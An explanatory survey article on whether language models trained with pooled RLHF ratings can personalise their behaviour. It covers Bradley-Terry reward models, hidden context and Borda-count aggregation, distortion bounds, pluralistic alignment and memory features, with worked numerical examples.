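# Personalised behaviour from models trained on pooled human ratings: whether it is possible and how it is measured

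## How pooled ratings train a model, and what counts as personalised behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters, most of them paid, compare answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually combine many raters' picks into one dataset and discard the record of who made each pick. The people who later use the model usually haven't rated any answers themselves. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way can still fit its answers to a particular user.

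RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It is now only one part of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it beside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and notes that language models now supply part of the feedback that once came only from people. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly shapes style, meaning how warm, long and heavily formatted an answer is. The pooled ratings therefore govern a part of the model's behaviour on which users are especially likely to differ, since a style that one person likes often irritates another.

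### From comparisons to a trained model

InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from an existing model, GPT-3, in three steps. First, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, and trained the reward model on them. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model limited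 how much the language model could exploit quirks in the scoring.

The reward model rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer y to a prompt x gets a score r(x, y), and the scores fix the chance that a rater picks one answer over another:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores counts. A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. To fit the scores to the data, developers adjust the reward model so as to lower its average loss, which for a single comparison is

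loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the rater's chosen answer already scores 3 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.05 and training changes little. If it scores 3 points lower, the loss is about 3.05, and training pushes its score up and the other's down, moving the chosen answer towards the lead.

Neither formula includes a term for the rater. The score is r(x, y), but a full account of the data would need r(x, y, z), where z is the person judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call z hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the main case here, though the term also covers things like the day of the week or the instructions a rater worked from. Without z, a reward model can at best fit an average over everyone who rated.

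*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a pool in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.6, so the direct answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If instead nobody has a firm view and each rater picks the direct answer six times in ten, the gap is again 0.41. The reward model is therefore the same whether or not the raters are divided into two camps. More ratings of the same sort would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

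The last step of training tilts the model further towards the majority's answer. In the simplest form of its objective, the language model maximises the score minus β times a measure of how far it has drifted from the starting model. At the exact optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a score gap of 0.41 would multiply the odds in favour of the direct answer by 1.5⁵⁰, which is over 600 million. Real training stops short of that optimum, but it still pushes the model towards giving everybody the majority's answer rather than a 60/40 mixture. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when there are many possible answers, the pooled scores rank them by a voting rule called the Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors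 optimises an implicit rule for adding up preferences, not the preferences of society.

### Whose judgement InstructGPT learned

OpenAI's pool had about 40 contractors, found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. They had done well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cut-off at 75% agreement. Of the 19 who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. More than 96% of the prompts were in English.

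The contractors whose rankings went into training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and contributed nothing to the training data, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Two people picking at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the contractors shared many preferences but still disagreed on roughly one comparison in four. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on rankings from four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, which is decent evidence that the scores carry over to similar people doing the same job under similar instructions, but rather weak evidence about anyone else. The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish between disagreements caused by slips, vague prompts and real differences of taste. Separating these would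 require several people's judgements of the same answers, but most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor because of the cost.

A rater can judge by personal taste or on behalf of someone else, and the difference matters for personalisation. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip a prompt if that was very unclear. But for the final evaluations, the researchers told contractors to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive themselves from an assistant helping with the task. The judgements therefore reflected both the contractors' guesses about what the writers wanted and their own preferences. The researchers acknowledged that contractors could misread what a writer meant, since they had only the text of the prompt.

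Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a different arrangement. Crowdworkers brought their own requests, chatted with the model, and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn, largely by their own sense of what "helpful" meant. The rater was therefore also the user, at least for the length of the conversation. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. One would expect lower agreement if people were judging by their own purposes, but Anthropic also did not select workers for agreement, and that alone might explain the figure. Either way, the judgements were pooled, and whatever was personal in them became hidden context.

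Lambert still lists two questions as open: whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) examined 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all of these papers used crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both. Kirk and colleagues also found that practice at the time often assumed preferences to be universal and stable.

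In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of their contractors, of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases, and of the customers who sent in the prompts. Most of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system to everyone's preferences at once. They suggested, as one option, models that could take on the preferences of particular groups, or that users could easily fine-tune or prompt to do so.

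### Differences in the prompt and differences between raters

Whether prompting can do that job depends on where the differences between people show up. Suppose someone writes, "I am a beginner. How does a heart valve work?" The prompt x now includes the person's level of knowledge. Even when trained on pooled ratings, the reward model can score a plain answer highly for this prompt and a technical answer highly for one that begins "I am a cardiologist". Raters are instructed to judge on the user's behalf, so even a contractor who is a doctor should favour the plain answer for the beginner, and forty raters with different tastes can all prefer the same answer. Below, *visible* differences are those that appear in the prompt.

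*Hidden* differences are those between raters who see the same prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on getting into college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but a serious loss to the students who need the grant. The difference is hidden because family income affects the ratings but is not in the input.

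But income is hidden here only because nobody wrote it down. If a student types "my parents earn $30,000 a year", it becomes part of the prompt, and a reward model could in principle score a mention of the grant highly for that student. Whether it would depends on whether the training data included enough prompts like this and whether the raters judged the responses as such a student would.

Much of the engineering of personalisation works this way, by making hidden differences between users visible to the model. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to condense evidence about a user into a short written summary of preferences, which is added to the prompt of a second model shared by all users. Commercial chatbots do something similar with memory features that carry information about a user from one session to the next; *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in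 Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among them. No summary can include a preference that the user has never shown in words or actions, and people are not always good at describing what they like.

### What counts as personalised

*Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) treats personalisation as a layer on top of an ordinary task, so an answer has to both do the task and fit the person. Personalised behaviour therefore means answering the same request differently for different users, in ways that suit each user better. Different answers alone are not enough. This definition excludes two things that are easily mistaken for personalised behaviour.

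Suppose a first-time buyer and an accountant both ask a language model to explain how a mortgage works. The model's behaviour is personalised if the buyer gets a walk-through of one monthly payment, the accountant gets the repayment formula, and each would have been worse served by the other's answer. Answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to who is asking. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a person who asks twice may get an example about a flat the first time and a farmhouse the second. If a new version of the model corrects an error in the interest calculation, everyone who asks benefits by the same amount, so the change is an improvement in general quality.

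The last condition suggests a test, which is to swap the answers. Let y_A be the answer that user A received and y_B the answer that user B received. Suppose each user's liking for an answer is the sum of a general quality that everyone values, q(y), and a personal part, t_A(y) or t_B(y). (Some of the personalised reward models that Gârbacea surveys split the score along these lines.) The total that A and B gain from having their own answers instead of each other's is

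[q(y_A) + t_A(y_A) − q(y_B) − t_A(y_B)] + [q(y_B) + t_B(y_B) − q(y_A) − t_B(y_A)] = [t_A(y_A) − t_A(y_B)] + [t_B(y_B) − t_B(y_A)]

In the swap test, users A and B each judge both their own answer and the other's, which cancels out general quality and leaves personal fit. Repeating the test over many requests also removes random variation, because an answer that varies by chance is as likely to suit the other user as the one it was written for. A plain average of satisfaction scores removes neither, and it rises, for example, whenever the model gets better at explaining mortgages to anyone. However, studies of personalisation often lack the judgements that the swap test requires.

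### Three forms of pluralism

Personalisation is part of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with training every model to a "Silicon Valley default". The usual vocabulary comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. The question "is it wrong to eat meat?" can illustrate all three.

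An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer in its response. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about eating meat, such a model would present the arguments from animal suffering, tradition and the environment, among others, and leave the reader to weigh them. It is difficult to decide which answers are reasonable, and counting too many as reasonable produces false balance.

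A steerable model takes a question and an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. For example, it can answer as a utilitarian would, by adding up pleasure and suffering, or from within a particular religion, by drawing on that religion's teaching. Somebody has to decide which attributes are allowed, and broad ones make stereotyped answers more likely.

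A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of a country's adults think eating meat is wrong, the model should say so in about 30 of 100 runs. This is useful for tasks such as simulating a survey, but someone has to choose the population first.

Personalisation is closest to the steerable form, the only one of the three whose input could specify a user, and Sorensen and colleagues name customisation as an important application of it. An Overton-pluralistic model can give every user the same survey of opinion, so swapping one user for another would change nothing. A distributional model varies its answers, but the variation follows the population and not the person asking, so it is random from that person's side.

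Steerability, as Sorensen and colleagues define it, still matches personalisation only loosely. They mostly have groups, values and schools of thought in mind, and an individual seldom fits any of these exactly. They also judge an answer by whether it is faithful to the chosen attribute, whereas a personalised answer has to suit the user. A vegetarian cooking for friends may want a recipe for roast lamb. An answer faithful to vegetarian principles would meet the criterion for steerability but would not help the cook.

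Researchers take three positions on whether a model trained on pooled ratings can behave in this way. Some, including Gârbacea, hold that pooling destroys the information personalisation needs, because one score per answer cannot record that different people wanted different things. Others hold that a pooled model can adapt well to an individual if the prompt contains enough information about that person. A third group holds that each person's ratings must stay linked to that person during training, because too much of what people want is never put into words. One way to keep that link is to use a reward model that takes the user's identity or past choices as an input.

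## The case that pooling removes what personalisation needs

In a position paper, Gârbacea argues that language models should learn the preferences of individuals, because a single reward signal serves an "average user" who may not exist. The mismatch grows with each preference on which a person differs from most raters. Someone who differs only on formality may lose little, but someone who also differs on length and level of detail gets responses that don't suit them in any of the three respects. Gârbacea calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in a single size. Ratings are also collected at one moment, while users change, for instance as a novice becomes an expert.

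She wants style, tone and format to follow the user, but factual accuracy and safety rules to stay the same for everybody. Within those bounds, she expects personalisation to help people with minority tastes without disadvantaging the majority. One objection is that hundreds of millions of people already use pooled models and seem content. She replies that these users have no personalised model to compare with, and that average satisfaction hides the people who are poorly served. The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how many such people there are or how much they lose.

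Part of her case comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its most famous result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The group ranking is consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
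- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- No single person dictates the result.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, whatever they think of C.

Gârbacea uses Arrow's theorem only as motivation. She grants that its formal conditions do not carry over directly, because the theorem is about rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits continuous scores to probabilities of choice. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that theorists have long got around Arrow's result by combining numerical values or probabilities instead of rankings. Gârbacea keeps Arrow's idea that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, but finding out whose preferences RLHF favours requires a theorem about RLHF itself.

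### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved one. Suppose developers fit Bradley-Terry scores to unlimited ratings of randomly chosen pairs of answers, and any answer can take any score. If the ratings depend on hidden context, such as who the rater was, the fitted scores put the answers in the order of their Borda counts. For n answers, the Borda count of answer a is

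BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, and an answer compared with itself counts as ½. The Borda count is therefore the chance that an answer beats one picked at random.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, once training has minimised the loss, an answer that wins more often on average has a higher score. The main step goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the minimum, the scores correctly predict each answer's average win rate over its opponents. This predicted average rises with the answer's score, so ranking answers by score also ranks them by average win rate. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

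Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, in that order, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. With C set at 0, the fitted scores in this example are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, which imply that only 42% of raters prefer A to B. No three scores can reproduce all three win rates, and the best-fitting scores reverse the majority preference between A and B. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards B for everyone.

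Nobody ranks C first, but including it can change whether A or B wins. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers that developers draw for comparison. The rule therefore breaks the last of Arrow's conditions, and the choice of which answers to show raters can change whose favourite the model learns. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

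Another rule would disappoint other people. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so everyone gets A, and 40% get the answer they like least. Borda avoids that by choosing B, but it tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over ones that some people love, and critics have long complained that this rewards blandness.

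But giving A to the first group and B to the second would give everyone their first choice, which no single answer can do. Compared with giving everyone B, this makes the 60% better off without making the 40% worse off, as Gârbacea expects. It requires knowing which group each user belongs to, however. If the model misclassifies one of the 40% as one of the 60%, that person gets their last choice instead of their first.

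Shirali and colleagues also give a precise version of Gârbacea's "mediocrity". Three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries average 1.33 each, and medium ones average 1. Yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count, because two of the three groups slightly prefer it to the long summary and two slightly prefer it to the short one. Once the raters' choices include Bradley-Terry randomness, it wins only about 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative.

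Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count ranks answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The ranking becomes unreliable when some answers divide people far more than others, as information about the Pell Grant does.

### Why a 50% vote is ambiguous

Each comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues use two imaginary populations to show why this matters. Everyone in both populations values answer A at 0. In the first, half the people value answer B at 3 and half at −1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3. B wins 50% of the comparisons in both populations, although on average it is better than A in the first and worse in the second. No number of these comparisons would be enough to tell which population the raters came from.

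The 60/40 split is also ambiguous because the raters might have had lasting tastes or no firm view at all. Suppose instead that 1,000 people each compare A and B once, and each option gets 500 votes. If half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, a model that gives everyone A satisfies half of them, while a personalised one could satisfy them all. If nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random because they have to choose, personalisation would achieve nothing.

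Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous single choices cannot distinguish an evenly split population from an indifferent one, however many choices developers collect. A pooled reward model cannot distinguish them either. It can distinguish unanimous raters from evenly split ones, because unanimity produces a large gap between the scores of the two responses and an even split produces none. Gârbacea slightly overstates the point when she writes that it cannot.

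Asking the same people again resolves the ambiguity. A firm fan of A picks A both times, while an indifferent person picks differently half the time. Let D_diff be the chance that two different people disagree about a pair, and D_same the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. Saravanan and colleagues showed that

D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where τ measures lasting differences between people, from 0 for none to 1 for a population of firm fans split down the middle. Two different people disagree half the time in both populations above. The fans never contradict themselves, so the difference is 0.5 and τ is 1. The indifferent contradict themselves half the time, so the difference is 0 and so is τ. For a case in between, suppose that each fan picks their favourite only 80% of the time. One person then gives two different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and τ is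 0.36.

The formula assumes that tastes stay the same between the two occasions and that, apart from those tastes, the first choice does not affect the second. A rater who remembers an arbitrary first choice and repeats it would appear to have a lasting preference, so researchers would need to leave some time between the two ratings. They would also need a record that both ratings came from the same person, though not the person's name, and pooling discards that record. A "no preference" option separates people who are indifferent from people who waver, but it does not show whether those who choose have lasting tastes.

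Few public datasets would allow such a test. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the preference dataset HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, with no rater identities, and another, PRISM, has one participant per conversation, so no two people rate the same item. A third, MultiPref, has four labels for each of 10,461 comparisons, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. Labels from different people can show how often they disagree with one another, but not how often each would change their mind.

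Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy that does not require knowing who gave each rating. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and a wide range marks the answer as contested. Developers can then investigate contested answers or steer the language model away from them. But the range does not show who would like an answer, and it can be wide because raters' tastes differ or because their ratings are erratic.

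### How much a single reward can cost

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They assume that raters fall into a finite number of groups, that a Bradley-Terry model describes each group's choices, and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer. Let φ* be the weights that fit the pooled ratings, and φ_u the weights that fit group u alone. With unlimited data,

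‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

Here η(u) is the group's share of the raters, D is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how much more distinctive the group's preferences are than those of the other groups. If there are only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. The smaller and more unusual the group, the further the pooled weights must be from its own. A second bound shows that the language model's answers must also earn less reward, by the group's own standard, than those of a model trained for the group alone. "Impossibility" here means that one reward cannot be ideal for groups that want different things. We cannot tell from the bounds whether the loss is large enough for users to notice.

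Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups, with a prompt describing each group's preferences, and trained one reward model on all the ratings. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected by chance. The simulated groups had deliberately different tastes, so these figures illustrate how pooling can disadvantage a minority but do not estimate the size of the effect among real people.

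Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting raters into groups by their choices, fitting a reward model to each group, and training one language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. In one test, with GPT-4 judging for the minority, this model's answers beat the starting model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for ordinary RLHF on data where the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. The sorting requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. The result is still one model for everybody, so it spreads dissatisfaction more evenly across groups but doesn't fit its answers to the individual user.

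A more modest hope for pooling is that it at least serves people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examined this by borrowing the concept of distortion from voting theory. Distortion is the average benefit from the best possible single model, divided by the average benefit from the model that training actually produces, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers by a Bradley-Terry model in which a number s multiplies the difference in value. A larger s means more reliable choices. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

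(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

This is about 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.5 for s = 5. At s = 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, yet even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable benefit.

The proof uses a population in which a few people have a strong preference. For s = 5, about 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so the vote splits evenly on every pair of answers. The special answer is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but it can't be identified from the ratings.

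Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head votes, achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. When s is large, RLHF's distortion can be about twice as high, even if the model is free to move any distance from its starting point. If training limits that distance, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. These are worst cases, based on populations that Gölz and colleagues constructed to be difficult, and typical losses could be much smaller.

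Collecting more than one comparison per person could help, because someone who repeatedly chooses the special answer reveals that the minority exists. RLHF does not use such patterns, so the same lower bound applies however many comparisons each user makes. Shirali and colleagues designed a training method that uses them, and found that pairing each rating with one other from the same person is enough for an approximate correction.

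### When the difference is visible

Distortion compares a model with the best single model, so it leaves out whatever people could gain from getting different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally large groups and two answers. The first group values the first answer at 1 and the second at 0, and the second group does the reverse. Any fixed answer, or any random mixture of the two, is worth 0.5 on average. A model that is told which group the user is in can give everyone an answer worth 1.

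Brodkey and colleagues then proved that one comparison per person is enough to achieve the best guarantee of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even when groups overlap, if group membership is visible in both training and use. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and training allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. But if the visible information is unrelated to people's tastes, the earlier limit still applies. When they tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning that ignored the groups.

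The case against pooling is much narrower when users can describe themselves in the prompt, because the theorems about Borda count and distortion deal with one prompt at a time. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 in favour of direct answers over careful caveats, and a user adds "I like careful caveats" to a question. If raters judge on that user's behalf, perhaps 95% of them will choose the careful answer. The Borda winner is then the answer this user wants, so pooling does the user no harm even though the theorem still holds.

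Siththaranjan and colleagues ran into this when they tried to make the rating criterion hidden context in Anthropic's data, where some ratings judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness ratings came with prompts written to provoke harmful behaviour, so the pooled reward model inferred the criterion from the prompt, scoring answers to harmful requests by harmlessness and answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness. To hide the criterion, the researchers had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. The pooled reward model then preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone. The ratings were pooled both before and after the relabelling, which changed only whether the prompt revealed the criterion.

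The minority in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment could also have been visible, because a written prompt told GPT-4 what each group liked, and a user with the same tastes could have typed much the same words. Gârbacea accepts that including stated preferences or past conversations in the prompt can personalise a model without retraining, though she expects summaries of long histories to lose detail and prompts to change style more easily than reasoning. She also cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. Those gains suggest that adapting to individuals is worthwhile, but they don't show that a model must train on each individual's ratings to do it.

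Pooling therefore makes the default answer, given before people reveal anything about themselves, a poor fit for some of them. Developers cannot find out how many from anonymous single ratings alone. The model may still be able to adapt once it has been told about the user. The theorems apply fully to tastes that people never mention or cannot describe. Methods such as variational preference learning try to handle this case by inferring a person's tastes from a few of their choices. The theorems also apply fully if raters ignore what the prompt reveals about the user. If raters read "I like careful caveats" and choose by their own taste anyway, the vote stays at 60 to 40 and the user still gets the direct answer.

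## The case that a pooled model can adapt to what it is told

A reward model scores the prompt and the answer together, so pooled ratings can teach a model to give people what they say they want. This works only if enough raters judge answers by the request instead of their own taste, and we can calculate how many are needed.

### How many raters must follow the request

Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones. A prompt asks for a long answer, and the raters compare a long answer with a short one. A share q of them judge by the request. The rest judge by their own taste, with the same 60/40 split as the whole pool. The long answer's share of the vote is then

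q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.6q

and it wins if this is more than 0.5, which means that q must be more than one sixth. If 90% of raters like short answers, the long answer's share is 0.1 + 0.9q, and q must be more than four ninths. In general, if a share m of raters dislike what the prompt asks for, q must be more than 1 − 1/(2m). That threshold never goes above one half, so even a style that every rater personally dislikes will win if most of them follow the request.

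The table gives the long answer's vote for several values of q and the score gap a reward model would learn from that vote.

| Raters who follow the request | Vote if 60% like short answers | Score gap | Vote if 90% like short answers | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 | 10% | −2.20 |
| 25% | 55% | 0.20 | 33% | −0.73 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 85% | 1.73 | 78% | 1.24 |
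| 90% | 94% | 2.75 | 91% | 2.31 |

A narrow majority among raters is less dependable than a wide one, because reward models make errors and training stops well short of its theoretical optimum. Suppose 90% of raters prefer short answers and 10% prefer long ones, but half of each group favour whichever length the user requests. A request for a short answer then has the support of 95% of raters, which gives a score gap of 2.9, while a request for a long answer has the support of only 55%, a gap of 0.2. Both users should get what they asked for, but a small error in the scores is enough to give the second user a short answer instead.

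The calculation assumes that raters who follow requests have the same mix of tastes as everyone else. In the 60/40 case, if the raters who follow requests all like long answers anyway, their votes don't change and the short answer still wins. If they all like short answers, slightly more than 10% of the pool is enough to make the long answer win.

It also assumes that the followers can tell from the prompt what the user wants. "Please answer at length" is clear, but "I have just been diagnosed with diabetes" doesn't indicate how long the answer should be, so even a conscientious rater has to guess. If this user wants a long answer and the followers guess correctly only 70% of the time, the threshold in the 60/40 case doubles to one third. If their guesses are no better than chance, the long answer cannot win, however many followers there are.

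Finally, the training data must include enough prompts that state wishes, and enough pairs of answers that differ in the way the wish describes, since a reward model learns very little about requests for length from a choice between two long answers. The reward model must also generalise to wishes that no rater saw. InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, so q was probably well above one sixth for them, but we cannot work out its value from their agreement rates.

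### Training on requests that reverse the preference

Developers can also write the requests themselves instead of waiting for users to supply them. One way is to vary the system message, a standing text that comes before the user's words and tells the model how to behave. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee et al., 2024) takes this approach. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) describes a simpler experiment in which the mechanism is easy to see.

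Gallego started from four scoring guides, each for a style of writing, and had strong language models write answers that would score low, moderately or extremely high on each. The same models summarised each guide and target score in a system message of two or three sentences. Asked for a film review, for example, a model might write one review full of fragments and absurd connections and another in conventional prose. Both reviews went into the training data twice, with the first marked as better after a system message asking for fragmented, illogical text and the second marked as better after one asking for clear, conventional writing.

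The system messages remove the disagreement. Without them, each review would win once and lose once, and the score gap would be zero. We cannot interpret an even split like this when the ratings are anonymous.

Gallego trained five models, ranging from 4 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 900 examples using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the models' answers against the guides. The share of answers in the intended one of three bands rose from 52–68% before training to 76–83% after it. Before training, the intended and actual levels already had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.92. The models were therefore already changing their answers in the right direction when told to, and training mainly corrected the size of the change.

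In this experiment q was 1 by construction, because the winner always matched the system message. The test used the same scoring guides as the training, with a language model as the judge. The experiment is good evidence that one shared model can learn to switch between opposite preferences, but it does not show how well the model would handle preferences absent from its training.

Real users also often want several things at once. Fritz (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested how finely prompts can control qualities such as humour and persuasiveness. Several models often did worse when the prompt specified two qualities instead of one, even though the two should in principle be separable. This is a problem for the users Gârbacea worries about, who differ from the average in several ways.

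### Memory and custom instructions

Commercial assistants store users' preferences so that people don't have to restate them with every question. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), a consumer's comparison of the main products, describes how this worked in September 2026. Users write custom instructions once, and the assistant includes them in every later chat. ChatGPT allowed 1,500 characters of instructions on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans, and Claude, Gemini and Grok had a similar feature. With memory, the assistant automatically keeps details from earlier conversations. Several assistants also offered projects, which are folders with their own instructions and files, so the same person could have different preferences for different kinds of work. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, keeps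 notes on users' preferences and feedback.

All of these features can work by adding text to the prompt, so the underlying model can stay the same for everybody. They do seem to affect the answers people get. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini put benchmark questions and some others to their own chat interfaces, and the same question could get markedly different answers in different people's sessions. This shows that answers vary between users, but not that they suit the users who receive them.

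Knowing about a user sometimes makes an assistant's answer worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* includes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly defined the time value of money, then added unnecessary details from the user's profile. In other cases, a model needlessly framed a standard definition around the user's occupation or emotional state, or turned a neutral question into advice about their life. The paper reports that, across 13 models, adding profiles and retrieved memories lowered scores for avoiding irrelevant personalisation by an average of 45.9%. Models also offered a narrower range of answers.

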